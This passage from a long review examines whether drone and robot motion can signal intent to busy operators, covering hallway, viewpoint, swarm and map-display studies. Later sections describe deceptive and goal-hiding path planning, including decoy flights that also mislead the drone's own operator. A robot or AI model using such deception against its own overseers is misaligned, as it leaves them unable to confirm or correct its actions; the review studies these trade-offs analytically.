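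Movement is also a poor way to show doubt. In Mullen and colleagues' system, an unsure robot helps towards all the likely goals at once. A drone that did the same would fly due north between the crossings, and the operator couldn't tell whether it was unsure or heading for something in the middle. Mullen and colleagues instead displayed the likely paths in a headset and used a wristband to alert the person when the likely goals called for very different movements. Ten people used the system while playing a game on another screen. They scored higher in the game with the wristband, and spent the least time steering the robot with the headset and wristband together. For the drone, such a point comes well before the river, when a wrong choice starts to waste significant time. An alert there would prompt the operator to choose the bridge or the ford, without relying on them to notice anything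 about the flight.

A drone's motion doesn't show whether it has understood a constraint that isn't yet in force. A drone told to stay south of the river flies the same way for the whole eight minutes whether or not it has missed that part of the order. It could try to show that it knows a rule by obeying it early, for instance by keeping to a height limit from take-off when the limit applies only near the bridge. But an operator would see the same thing if the software had picked a hundred metres for some other reason.

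Conditions for stopping are the hardest to confirm through movement, because they may never arise. An operator who orders the drone to turn back if there are people on the bridge can't learn from its flight whether it will, until there are people on the bridge.

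## Can a busy operator read intent from the movement of drones and robot groups?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people had little to do except watch the robot. A drone operator may be answering a radio call while launching other drones, and may see each one only as a symbol on a map. The operator could easily miss a bend in a drone's path that anyone watching closely would notice.

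### Meeting a robot in a hallway

The best evidence about distracted people comes from pedestrians. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports two University of Michigan studies of 45 people each. Participants walked up and down a mock hallway two metres wide, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, and met a slow wheeled robot head-on on every trip.

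The study without distraction compared five ways of steering the robot. One was purely functional, one made the robot's destination legible, and three made it legible whether the robot would pass on the left or the right. The first of these three picked the side at random, the second picked the side the person seemed less likely to take, and the third, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the robot and the person were already drifting towards.

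The researchers measured how early the person and the robot settled how to pass each other. At each moment, they calculated how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once that predicted gap stayed above 0.8 metres, and recorded how long before the closest approach this happened. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

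| What the robot's steering signalled | Time from resolving the conflict to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, picked at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Passing side, the one the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

At their average walking speed, participants covered about 1.8 metres in 1.63 seconds and about 30 centimetres in 0.28 seconds. All three passing-side methods did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

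Signalling the destination failed because the hallway had only two ends and everyone knew which one the robot was going to. The most legible path to that end was also the most predictable one, straight down the middle and into the participant's way. Participants needed to know whether to go left or right. Similarly, a drone that bends its path to rule out the ford doesn't help an operator who is sure it is going to the bridge but wants to know which side it will inspect.

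The researchers chose this timing measure after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. It also doesn't separate how well people read the robot's motion from how much room the robot gave them, since a robot that moves aside early resolves part of the conflict whether or not anyone understands it. Participants' answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading didn't differ significantly between the five methods.

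In the distraction study, 45 new people did the same job while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. Conflicts were resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the method that chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and 0.81 seconds with no signalling. Social Momentum's advantage over no signalling, about 1.5 seconds, was much the same as without distraction. People also changed speed less abruptly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the robot that did not signal. But their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly, even for competence, which undistracted people had rated higher for both adaptive methods.

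The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without working out what it means.

The distraction was fairly mild. Distracted participants rated the mental demand at 8.6 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 4.1 for the attentive group, and 91% of them answered every question correctly. The attentive group was the 45 people from the earlier study, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

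### Pedestrians and operators

A pedestrian who misreads a robot soon finds out. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini et al., 2021) describes walking among others as a task in which everyone takes everyone else into account and so influences them. If a person and a robot step into each other's way, both can try again. When they keep guessing wrong and sidestep back and forth, roboticists call it the "reciprocal dance". A drone operator who misreads a flight gets no such feedback, because the drone carries on and nothing in its movement shows the mistake.

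Pedestrians can also step aside without knowing why, whereas an operator has to notice the drone's movement, remember the order, decide that the two don't match and send a correction. The hallway researchers suggest that legible motion helps distracted pedestrians because they don't have to think about it. If so, it may help operators much less.

The hallway robot was also hard to overlook, because it came straight at people in a narrow space. A drone flies away from its operator, who might not look at it in the first minute. Fraune and Knepper argue more generally that a motion's legibility depends on the observer's role, because the role determines what context the observer has. The hallway studies show that some benefit can remain when people are doing a second task, but they don't show that an operator doing one would recognise a wrong destination.

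The hallway paper models distraction by lowering the strictness setting in the observer model, so that the same movement shifts the observer's belief less. The drone example used a setting of 5 per kilometre. Halving it for a distracted operator lowers the probability that the modelled observer assigns to the ford halfway through the flight, from 0.73 to 0.62 on the straight path and from 0.94 to 0.80 on the bent path. To get back to 0.94, the drone would have to swing out to about (3.5, 5), which adds about 80 seconds to the flight instead of ten.

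That describes someone who half-watches the whole flight. An operator on a radio call is more likely to look away completely for a minute and then look back, which is more like losing sight of a robot behind an obstacle.

### When part of the path is hidden

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa) adapts the observer model to a robot that goes out of sight. While the robot is hidden, the observer can only estimate its position. Once it reappears, the model's goal probability depends on its current position, not on the route it took while hidden.

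Bending the path out of sight therefore achieves nothing by itself. Their planner flies nearly straight through the hidden stretch and spends the saved distance on a bigger bend where the observer can see it. (Planners can also exploit such gaps to keep a path hidden, as *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes, which matters when an opponent is watching.)

In a test, 94 people watched a dot cross a grey area that hid it except through one small window. The planner that took account of the hidden area sent the dot past the window, while the ordinary legible planner swung wide and missed it. People guessed the dot's goal after 6, 12 and 18 seconds. They did about equally well with both paths at 6 and 18 seconds, when the dot was in plain view, but did better with the path past the window at 12 seconds. Overall, the planner that took account of the hidden area scored significantly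 higher (p = 0.010).

The similar results at 18 seconds fit the model and suggest that an operator who looks away can catch up with one look at the drone's position. But placing the bend well requires knowing when the operator is looking. The grey area was fixed in advance, but radio calls come at unpredictable times.

### The same path from another angle

A path that is clear from one angle can be ambiguous from another. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand bottle, a swing to the right is obvious from above or from across the table, but someone sitting beside the robot can barely see it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore project the path and the goals onto the flat picture the observer sees, and calculate how legible the path is in that picture. From the side, the further bottle appears higher up, so the planner exaggerates the reach upwards instead of to the right. The new path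 is no less efficient for the robot, but it is less clear from above.

With a simple dot seen from the side, the adapted path scored significantly higher among 196 viewers (p = 0.040), but several people thought the dot was switching to the other goal as it came down at the end. With a simulated robot arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time on the adapted path and 20% on the ordinary legible one. If they were choosing between two bottles, as the pictures suggest, both figures are below the 50% expected by chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's path may not be enough from some angles, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well. In *Legible Robot Pointing*, the size of the improvement also varied with the observer's viewpoint.

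An operator looking at a map sees the drone from directly above, which is the best angle for seeing a sideways bend in its path. The view from the drone's own camera is quite different. Nikolaidis and colleagues include a similar case in their examples of observers with a limited view: a bomb-disposal operator who drives a robot using its on-board camera.

Suppose the camera points straight ahead. On the straight path to the ford, the ford is in the centre of the picture from the start and the bridge is 11 degrees to the left. On the bent path, the drone sets off 17 degrees east of north, so the ford is 11 degrees left of centre, the bridge is 22 degrees left, and the drone appears to be heading for neither. The straight path is easier to read through the camera but the bent path is easier to read on the map, so a planner would have to choose the path according to which view the operator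 is using.

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni studied how much of a robot's path a person can see. They showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter in a simulated restaurant, filmed from five seats at one table, facing different directions. Viewers used a slider to show how sure they were that the robot was coming to their table rather than the other one. Some paths were ordinary legible ones, and others were fitted to the view from one seat. From the worst seat, the robot was in view for 25% of an ordinary path and about 44% of a fitted one.

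Paths fitted to a viewer's seat helped people with a partial view be sure of the goal for longer, but did not help people who could see the whole room. A path fitted to one seat was often less clear from the others. If a pilot watches the camera feed while a colleague watches the map, a path that suits one may confuse the other.

Unexpectedly, when the robot was coming to the viewer's own table, people with some of the worst views became unsure again more often on the fitted paths than on the ordinary ones. From one seat, this happened 0.81 times per video on the fitted path, compared with 0.38 on the ordinary one. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the sharp turns caused this. The observer model calculates the goal from distances, but when asked how they had decided, 158 people mentioned the direction of movement and only 63 mentioned distance.

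The bent path to the ford has such a turn. At the halfway point, where the formula gives the ford a probability of 0.94, the drone turns 22 degrees to the left. An operator who judges its goal by its direction may think it has just switched to the bridge. A smooth curve would make the change less sudden, but the drone would still have to come back west at some point.

### Flying so that people can read it

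Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, note that someone near a flying robot may find it hard to tell whether it is carrying out their instructions properly. To make drones easier to read, they broke flights into 11 basic parts, such as taking off, approaching a person and avoiding an object, and altered the movement in three ways borrowed from animation. The drone could fly in an arc, speed up and slow down gradually (easing), or first move slightly backwards (anticipation).

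Szafir and colleagues tested the three changes with short videos of a virtual drone in a warehouse, covering ten situations with every combination of the changes. Viewers chose what the drone would do next from four options, such as flying to the left of an object or stopping in front of it. From these videos, the researchers conclude only that the altered motion might communicate intent more effectively. Their second experiment put people near a real drone. Participants preferred the altered flight path, thought it more natural and felt safer. These are good reasons to use it around people, but people can feel safe near a drone without knowing where it is going.

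The changes also suit short flights better than long ones. In the videos, anticipation meant flying backwards for 30% of the distance. A drone bound for the ford would fly three kilometres south before turning round, which adds about five minutes. During those three kilometres, the observer model would give the ford a probability of 0.44, making the bridge slightly more likely. Easing covered the first 15% of each flight. On the way to the ford, the drone would take over three minutes to fly its first kilometre and a half instead of 75 seconds, so the operator would have even less information early in the flight. Of the three changes, only the arc makes sense over ten kilometres, and it is much the same as the bend.

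Later work shows how much people's interpretation of a drone's flight depends on the answers they have in mind. In Bevins and Duncan's *Aerial Flight Paths for Communication*, 64 people watched videos of a drone flying eight repeated patterns, such as a circle or a spiral, and chose what each one meant. Half chose between two meanings, and the other half chose from seven.

Most people took the spiral to mean "landing", whether they chose from two options (88%) or seven (59%). The most popular reading of the figure-of-eight changed with the number of options. Given two, 84% of people thought the drone had lost a sensor, but given seven, the most popular choice, at 41%, was that it was changing position. Observers with a short list of possible meanings can largely agree on one that they would drop if the list were longer.

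Participants leaned towards everyday meanings such as landing or asking for attention, and agreed less on technical ones such as a lost sensor, which may be more useful to an operator. A drone could show technical meanings in ways other than movement. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating directionality in flying robots*, found that three added signals helped people predict a drone's direction.

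Bevins and Duncan also found that people agreed most on simple motions. Participants took back-and-forth movement to mean "follow me", side-to-side movement to mean "stay back", and up-and-down movement to mean landing. The up-and-down movement would not show on a map.

### Groups with one destination

There is much less evidence about groups. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers have extended legible motion to teams of robots. The hallway researchers cite a 2021 paper by Kim and Follmer on making swarm motion readable at a glance through the robots' paths, their collective behaviour and features that catch the eye before a person deliberately looks for them. They list it among studies in which people watch robots without interacting with them.

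Experiments on drone swarms have mostly measured people's impressions of the swarm. *Towards Affective Drone Swarms* (2018) is a preliminary online study of the emotions that people see in a swarm's motion. In *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication* (2020), a group of drones formed an X and beeped when somebody came near. People rated the group as more lifelike and more humanlike than drones moving at random, and the researchers argue that the group conveyed an intention to block the way. Because the beep came with the X, the experiment can't separate the effect of the shape from that of the sound. The comparison with random motion also doesn't show that people could tell one purposeful formation from another.

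Suppose four drones fly together to the ford on straight paths. Under the observer model, if the operator treats them as four separate pieces of evidence, the probability of the ford at the halfway point is 0.98, compared with 0.73 for a single drone. But if one program chose the destination for all four, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.73. An operator watching a whole group head the wrong way might therefore become too sure that the group is right, or too sure that it is wrong.

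One of the four drones could also signal for the whole group by flying the bent path while the others fly straight. If the operator knows that all four have the same destination, the bent path alone raises the probability to 0.94, and only one drone flies the extra ten seconds. But at the halfway point that drone is a kilometre from the rest, and the operator may think that the group has split up or that the drone has a fault.

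The spacing between drones can show how far away their goal is, which a single drone's direction can't. Suppose the four drones take off in a line 1.5 kilometres wide and converge on one point. After four kilometres, the line will have narrowed to 900 metres if the goal is ten kilometres away, but to 750 metres if it is eight kilometres away. A single drone would look the same flying to either goal along the same line. This only works if the operator knows that the drones will converge, since a group flying in formation to its goal keeps its spacing.

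Shapes work differently because an X has no natural connection with the ford. The operator would have to learn in advance what it stands for, as with a flag signal, and an operator who forgot couldn't work it out by thinking about efficient routes.

### What a bend looks like on a map

No experiment covered here tested how well people read legible motion from symbols on a map, so the following example uses assumed figures. The map is 1,000 pixels high, and each drone's symbol is 24 pixels wide. The operator may zoom in on one flight or zoom out to keep several on the screen.

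| | Map shows 12 km from top to bottom | Map shows 60 km from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Distance flown after one minute | 100 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Gap between straight flights to the bridge and the ford after one minute | 20 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Sideways shift due to the bend after one minute | 19 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Sideways shift due to the bend at the halfway point | 83 pixels | 17 pixels |

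On the close-up map, the bend takes about 77 seconds to move the drone sideways by the width of its symbol. On the wide map, the bend never moves it that far. For the symbol to be a full width from where a straight flight would have put it after one minute on the wide map, the drone would have to fly almost due east, which an operator would probably take for a fault.

Formations shrink in the same way. A swarm 100 metres across fills about eight pixels on the close-up map and fewer than two on the wide one, so the operator can't see its shape. If the software draws the whole group as one symbol, the operator can't see its spacing or shape at any scale.

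The display can also help show where the drone is going. A trail behind each symbol preserves the early movement for an operator who was looking elsewhere, although on the wide map the first minute of trail is shorter than the symbol. The display could also draw a line ahead of the drone in its direction of travel, extended to the river. On the straight path to the ford, that line ends at the ford from the first seconds, two kilometres from the bridge. The operator can see that gap at either scale, since it is 167 pixels on the close-up map and 33 on the wide one. On the bent path, the line meets the river two kilometres east of the ford, where there is nothing to inspect. The bend would therefore make the flight harder to read with such a line on the screen, so the drone should fly straight.

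This matches what Taylor and colleagues found in the restaurant, where people relied mostly on direction. It also means a planner can't choose the most legible path without knowing what the display shows.

### Several drones in the first minute

How many drones an operator can check depends on how long each check takes and how much time there is between the movement becoming clear and the commit point. Suppose the launch site is three kilometres south of the river and the operator sends several drones at once with the same ambiguous order. Suppose also that checking each drone takes four seconds, including finding its symbol, remembering where it is meant to go and comparing the two.

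The bent path here goes through (1, 1.5), half a kilometre east of the straight one, and adds seven seconds to the flight.

| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer is 70% sure of the ford after | 34 s | 22 s |
| Commit point comes after | 58 s | 62 s |
| Drones the operator can check in between | 6 | 10 |
| Drones the operator can check if a correction takes 10 s | 3 | 7 |
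| Suspicion of the ford at the commit point, if the operator began 95% sure of the bridge | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Checking six or more drones for four seconds each takes at least 24 seconds. If the operator starts at launch, the first checks come too early to be much use, because after ten seconds a drone on the straight path has flown only 200 metres and the model's probability for the ford is 0.55. The operator would then need a second round of checks.

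The bend more than doubles the number of drones that the operator can check and still correct, which easily justifies its seven seconds if the operator can see it. After 22 seconds, a drone on the bent path is 32 pixels away on the close-up map from where a drone flying to the bridge would be, but only 6 pixels away on the wide map. If the drones are close enough together to fit on the close-up map, the operator can use the bend. If they are spread over a wide area, the operator either loses the benefit of the bend or has to zoom in on each drone in turn, which slows each check.

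Launching the drones a few seconds apart would spread out the operator's checks, because each drone's intent would become readable at a different time. Ten seconds between launches would be more than enough for a four-second check, but the tenth drone would leave 90 seconds after the first.

A radio call affects the operator's ability to check the drones more than anything the drones do. If the call takes the first 40 seconds and leaves the operator only the next 20, the straight path gives them time to check two drones and still correct one. An operator who sent ten drones to ten different places also has to remember all ten destinations, because the drones' movement can only show where they are going, not where they were supposed to go.

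## What happens when an opponent is also watching?

People other than the operator may be following the drone, by sight from the river or on radar. If the drone bends its path to make its destination clear to the operator, it reveals the destination to them too. An explicit preview sent over a protected link reaches only the operator.

### What the bend tells an opponent

An opponent can learn more from the bend than the operator does. Suppose the drone has understood the order and flies to the bridge, and an opponent initially thinks the bridge and the ford are equally likely. Halfway along, this opponent gives the bridge a probability of 0.94 if the drone's path bends west, compared with 0.73 if it is straight. The operator already expected the bridge and so learns almost nothing from the bend. An opponent who watches the whole flight becomes 90% sure of the destination about four and three-quarter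 minutes before arrival if the path bends, and about two and a half minutes before arrival if it is straight.

The opponent may also be better than the operator at reading the flight. The operator may be on the radio and see the drone as a small symbol on a wide map, while radar software can run the same kind of inference continuously. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) applies Bayes' rule to tracked objects to detect as early as possible whether they intend to enter a protected area. In its example, the probability of this intent rose sharply for one of two objects as it approached or turned towards the area. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) cites similar work on spotting hostile drones near airports.

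### Why the two observers have to differ

Under the goal-inference formula, watching a flight multiplies an observer's odds on a goal by a factor that depends on the track, the candidate goals and how strictly the observer expects efficiency. If the operator and the opponent share all three, the factor is the same for both. They may start from different odds, but a path that makes the bridge seem more likely to one also makes it seem more likely to the other, so no path can inform the operator without also informing the opponent.

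To lead a friend and an opponent to different conclusions about its goal, the drone has to use something that the opponent can't see or measure, or doesn't know. The table covers the halfway point of the bent flight to the bridge. A neutral friend who sees the whole track on a map puts the probability that the drone is heading for the bridge at 0.94.

| The opponent's situation | Opponent's probability of the bridge |
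|---|---|
| Sees the same track and has the same two candidate goals | 0.94 |
| Watches through a camera far to the east that points west | About 0.5 |
| Has one detector, midway between the crossings, that measures only distance | 0.5 |
| Sees the same track, but thinks the drone might also be going to a depot 5 km beyond the bridge | 0.43 |

The camera sees the two crossings one behind the other, and the bend is hard to see because it runs along the camera's line of sight. Nikolaidis and colleagues found the same problem with robot arms seen from the side. The detector can't tell the two flights apart either, because a flight to the bridge and the mirror-image flight to the ford are always the same distance from it.

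The depot lies on the line from the launch site through the bridge, so a flight to the bridge also looks like the start of a flight to the depot. The bend almost rules out the ford, but it hardly changes the probability the opponent assigns to the bridge, which is 0.42 on the straight path.

These advantages are easily lost. A second detector elsewhere would break the tie, and an opponent who learned that the order was to inspect a crossing would rule out the depot.

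### Paths for observers with different views

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (February 2026) describes a planner called DUBIOUS that uses differences in what observers can see. Each observer has a visible region of the map and a weight between −1 and 1, positive for friends and negative for opponents. The planner models every observer as inferring the goal with Dragan's formula, but only from the part of the path inside their own region. It plans paths to be highly legible to friends and highly illegible to opponents, where illegibility is one minus legibility.

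The planner starts from a straight path. In each of 1,000 rounds, it tries 100 random variations and shifts the path towards the better ones. The designer chooses in advance whether the robot heads for a decoy goal while opponents are watching or keeps out of their sight.

The table gives the legibility scores for three scenes with one friend and one opponent. A good path has a high score for the friend and a low one for the opponent.

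| Scene | Path | Friend's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two regions partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of the opponent's sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's region inside the opponent's, friend has four times the weight | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Opponent's region inside the friend's, opponent has four times the weight | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
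| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the regions only partly overlapped, the planner could help the friend and hinder the opponent at the same time. The opponent's score of zero is partly a convention, since someone who sees nothing can still guess. When one region lay inside the other, both scores fell by about the same amount.

The observers in these tests were all simulated. The planner has to know every region beforehand, the regions can't move, and the scenes contain no obstacles. The paths became more extreme the longer the planner ran, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's did without a trust region.

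A ridge halfway to the river could create this difference in view for the drone by hiding everything south of it from people at the crossings. The drone could swing out to (−1.5, 3), return to the midline at (0, 5) as it clears the ridge, continue north to (0, 8) and then turn to the bridge. This adds 52 seconds. A neutral friend with the full map gives the bridge a probability of 0.89 after a little under three minutes, while the opponent can't tell the crossings apart until just under two minutes before the drone arrives.

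The friend has to be watching at the right time, though. The formula ignores the route already flown, so the friend's estimate goes back to 0.5 once the drone returns to the midline. A real person would remember the swing to the west, but might think the drone had since switched to the ford.

### Plans that look different to a friend

A machine that carries out a series of separate actions can also choose actions that a friend and an opponent perceive differently. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) calls the general problem controlled observability. The observer sees only a signal from each action, and several actions can produce the same signal. The observer keeps track of every situation that fits the signals so far, and a goal remains possible if it holds in at least one of the situations left at the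 end. A plan hides the goal if at least k goals remain possible, and reveals it if at most j do.

A Fetch robot demonstrated both kinds of plan while adding sugar to a cup near a person who didn't know whether the recipe called for sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir something, then picked up an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass the container labelled "sugar".

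Hiding a goal usually took longer. In block-stacking problems, plans that kept five goals possible averaged 9.3 steps, compared with 6.9 for plans that left at most three, because the hiding plans included actions that only wasted time.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, then looked for single plans that do both. In their example, a truck delivers two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. The friend can read barcodes that show which factory a package came from, and the opponent can't tell the packages apart. There are six possible pairs. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has four pairs to choose from. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, and the opponent still has all six. (The truck is free to choose which pair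 to deliver, whereas a drone with an order to inspect the bridge can only choose how to get there.)

If all the goals are equally likely, a perfectly rational opponent left with at least k possible goals can identify the true one with a probability of at most 1/k, and a friend left with at most j can do so with a probability of at least 1/j. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that when both observers have the same sensor model, there is no trade-off to make between them. Even with different sensor models, the opponent ended up with only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend on three sets of harder problems with five candidate goals each. The tests were computational and had no human observers.

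Both papers count the goals that remain possible at the end of the plan, but an operator has to narrow them down before the commit point. A plan that reveals the bridge only in its last step would therefore count as fully legible but be useless for confirming an order.

The friend's advantage can also come from an agreement. An operator could arrange beforehand that the drone will always bend towards the crossing it isn't going to. An opponent who didn't know this would predict the wrong crossing on every flight, and so would an operator who forgot the agreement.

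All these methods depend on knowing the opponent. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the machine knows what both observers can sense. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) plans motion that hides a goal while staying within a set distance of an intended path. It leaves open how a machine could check what an opponent believes, whereas an operator can say whether a flight was clear.

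Sreedharan and colleagues add that an opponent who has the planning software could run it once for each candidate goal and see which one produces the observed signals. To prevent this, they have the machine pick a goal at random from those the plan keeps possible and plan as if it were the real one. It then follows a plan for its real goal that produces the same signals.

### Flying ambiguously on purpose

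If the opponent sees everything the operator sees, the drone can hide its destination from the opponent only by hiding it from the operator too. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) plans a robot's motion so that an intruder who knows its task and sees its exact position at every step can't be certain, a set time in advance, whether it will enter a secret region. The drone reaches the ford 100 seconds after the commit point. If it kept its destination uncertain until less than 100 seconds before arrival, an operator with the same view couldn't be certain in time to correct the drone.

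The table shows how this affects confirmation when the drone has misunderstood the order and is flying to the ford. Initially, the opponent favors neither destination and the operator is 95% sure the drone is going to the bridge.

| Flight to the ford | Extra flying time | Opponent's probability of the ford at the commit point | Operator's probability of the ford at the commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
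| Bent east through (1.5, 5) | 10 seconds | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Straight | None | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| North along the midline to (0, 8), then a turn | 9 seconds | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The ambiguous flight takes only nine seconds longer than the straight one, but it leaves the operator almost as sure of the bridge as before launch.

A decoy flight is worse for the operator, because it suggests the wrong destination. Suppose the drone has understood the order to fly to the bridge, but goes by way of (1.5, 5) to make an opponent expect it at the ford. This adds 38 seconds. Halfway along, the opponent gives the ford a probability of 0.94. The operator gives it 0.47 and may well recall a drone that was following the order. A drone that had misunderstood the order and used the bridge as its decoy would seem to be following the order until it turned.

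Such a decoy can keep working past the commit point. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a circle around each goal inside which that goal is always the most likely one, whatever path the machine took to get there. The circle around the ford has a radius of one kilometre, and the drone enters it 50 seconds before arriving.

Movement towards a decoy goal can mislead people. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths, and most commonly they exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. In later tests, this exaggeration deceived viewers better than staying ambiguous or switching between goals. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) found that two planning methods kept viewers' guesses wrong for up to half of the path, while another revealed the true goal after a quarter of it.

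Some participants in the experiments by Dragan and colleagues didn't believe a robot could deceive on purpose, and found other explanations for its movement. An operator who sees a decoy flight may similarly attribute it to a fault or a misunderstanding. The strategy that worked best for a single deception stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. Legible motion has the opposite problem, since a regular opponent would learn to read the drone from the same consistent bends as the operator.

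An operator can check even less when there are several drones. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes a planner that lets each machine in a group have its own goal and settings, and can change the false goals and the kind of deception every time it replans. The operator would see the drones change course repeatedly and couldn't tell a planned feint from a mistake.

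A drone that feints toward a decoy has to confirm its order through an explicit channel. If the operator is following it on a map, a radio link is often already sending its position, and that link could also carry the confirmation. The message should describe the decoy as well as the destination, because an operator who knows only that the drone is going to the bridge may recall it when it heads for the ford.

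## Can legible motion replace an explicit preview when time is short?

When there is no opponent to worry about, an operator can either launch the drone at once and watch how it moves, or read a preview first. The experiments closest to this choice compare movement with a vibration, a light or a picture of the plan. Most of them put the person beside the robot instead of at a map.

### Who goes first?

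People who cross paths on foot usually settle who goes first without explicit signals, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that in dense crowds they often wave each other through. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) gave a robot both implicit and explicit ways to communicate. Twelve people walked back and forth between two tables while a small wheeled robot crossed their path at right angles. The software favoured letting the person go first on some trips and the robot on others, and the person didn't know which.

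The simplest version of the robot only avoided collisions. A better one chose its movements by predicting how the person would react, so it slowed down early when giving way. The full version did the same and could also buzz a device the person wore. Three short pulses meant the person should go first, and one long pulse meant the robot would.

| | Avoids collisions only | Planned movement | Planned movement and vibration |
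|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot was giving way | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person passed in front when the robot was going first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

When the robot was giving way, most of the effect came from the planned movement. The vibration raised the share from 72% to 94%, but that difference isn't among those that Che and colleagues report as significant. When the robot was going first, the planned movement made no real difference. Half of the people still stepped out in front of it, and only the vibration corrected this.

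People can see a robot give way because it slows down, but a robot that will go first looks the same as one that is about to slow down. Similarly, an operator watching a drone fly straight can't tell whether it has settled on a crossing or will turn later.

The robot's movement could probably have done better. Che and colleagues point out that their planner didn't try to maximise legibility as Dragan's does. It also reacted to the person, so bold people who cut in front saw the robot slow down and learned what that meant, while timid people who hung back sometimes gave it no reason to slow down and never learned the signal. The vibration had the advantage of having only two possible messages, which everyone had learned beforehand. Ten of the 20 trips with each version were practice, and the researchers revealed the robot's intent after each practice trip.

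### Pedestrians and automated cars

Designers of automated cars face the same question at pedestrian crossings, with higher stakes. They can rely on pedestrians to read the car's braking, add an external display, or do both. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) briefly compare cars with robots. They find that cars mostly use text, symbols and sound, either to describe the car's state, such as cruising or yielding, or to advise the pedestrian. They attribute the difference from robots to the standard markings, signs and restrictions on roads.

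A display is most clearly useful in the seconds before a car starts braking. A car doing 50 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs 32 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from the crossing, it can carry on for two seconds before braking, and during that time it looks the same as a car that isn't going to stop. A sign could light up immediately, or the car could start braking immediately but more gently, and stop in the same place about two seconds later. Like the drone's bend, gentler braking takes slightly longer but makes the intention clear sooner.

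If pedestrians behave like the people who met Che's robot, they will learn a lot from a car's early braking but very little before the car brakes. A sign could fill that gap, but only for people who can see it and know what it means, and pedestrians don't get ten practice trips with every make of car to learn its sign. A sign telling someone to cross also implies that the next lane is safe, but the car doesn't control the traffic there. For these reasons, a sign should supplement braking rather than replace it.

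A drone operator is more like Che's participants than like a passer-by, because the operator is trained and sees the same display every day. This favours the explicit signal. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) notes that implicit communication often seems more natural but is hard to use in complex interactions that involve decisions, which also favours the explicit signal. Whether to stop a flight or let it continue is such a decision.

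### Watching an arm or checking its plan

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing a preview against watching the robot and stopping it if necessary. In the study, 32 people judged whether a Baxter robot's arm would hit any of the blocks on a crowded table. Each person judged the same 14 motions, half of which led to a collision, in three ways. With no preview, people watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. With a monitor or a headset, the arm stayed still and people studied a trail of virtual arms along the planned path.

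| | Watching with a stop button | Plan on a monitor | Plan in a headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Average time to judge a motion | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37 | 42 | 35 |

People who only watched did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The headset was significantly more accurate than either alternative. The monitor was not significantly more accurate than watching (p = 0.065), and people found it harder to use than the stop button. They had to move a virtual camera with a mouse and keyboard to see around the blocks. A clumsy preview can therefore take 19 seconds and improve accuracy very little. Review times on the monitor also had a standard deviation as large as the average, so some reviews are likely to take far longer than is typical.

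The comparison with watching the arm move has weaknesses. All participants watched the arm first, so they had already seen all 14 motions when they reached the previews. Rosen and colleagues call it a less direct comparison because the arm moved in one case and not in the others. The motions also weren't designed to be legible.

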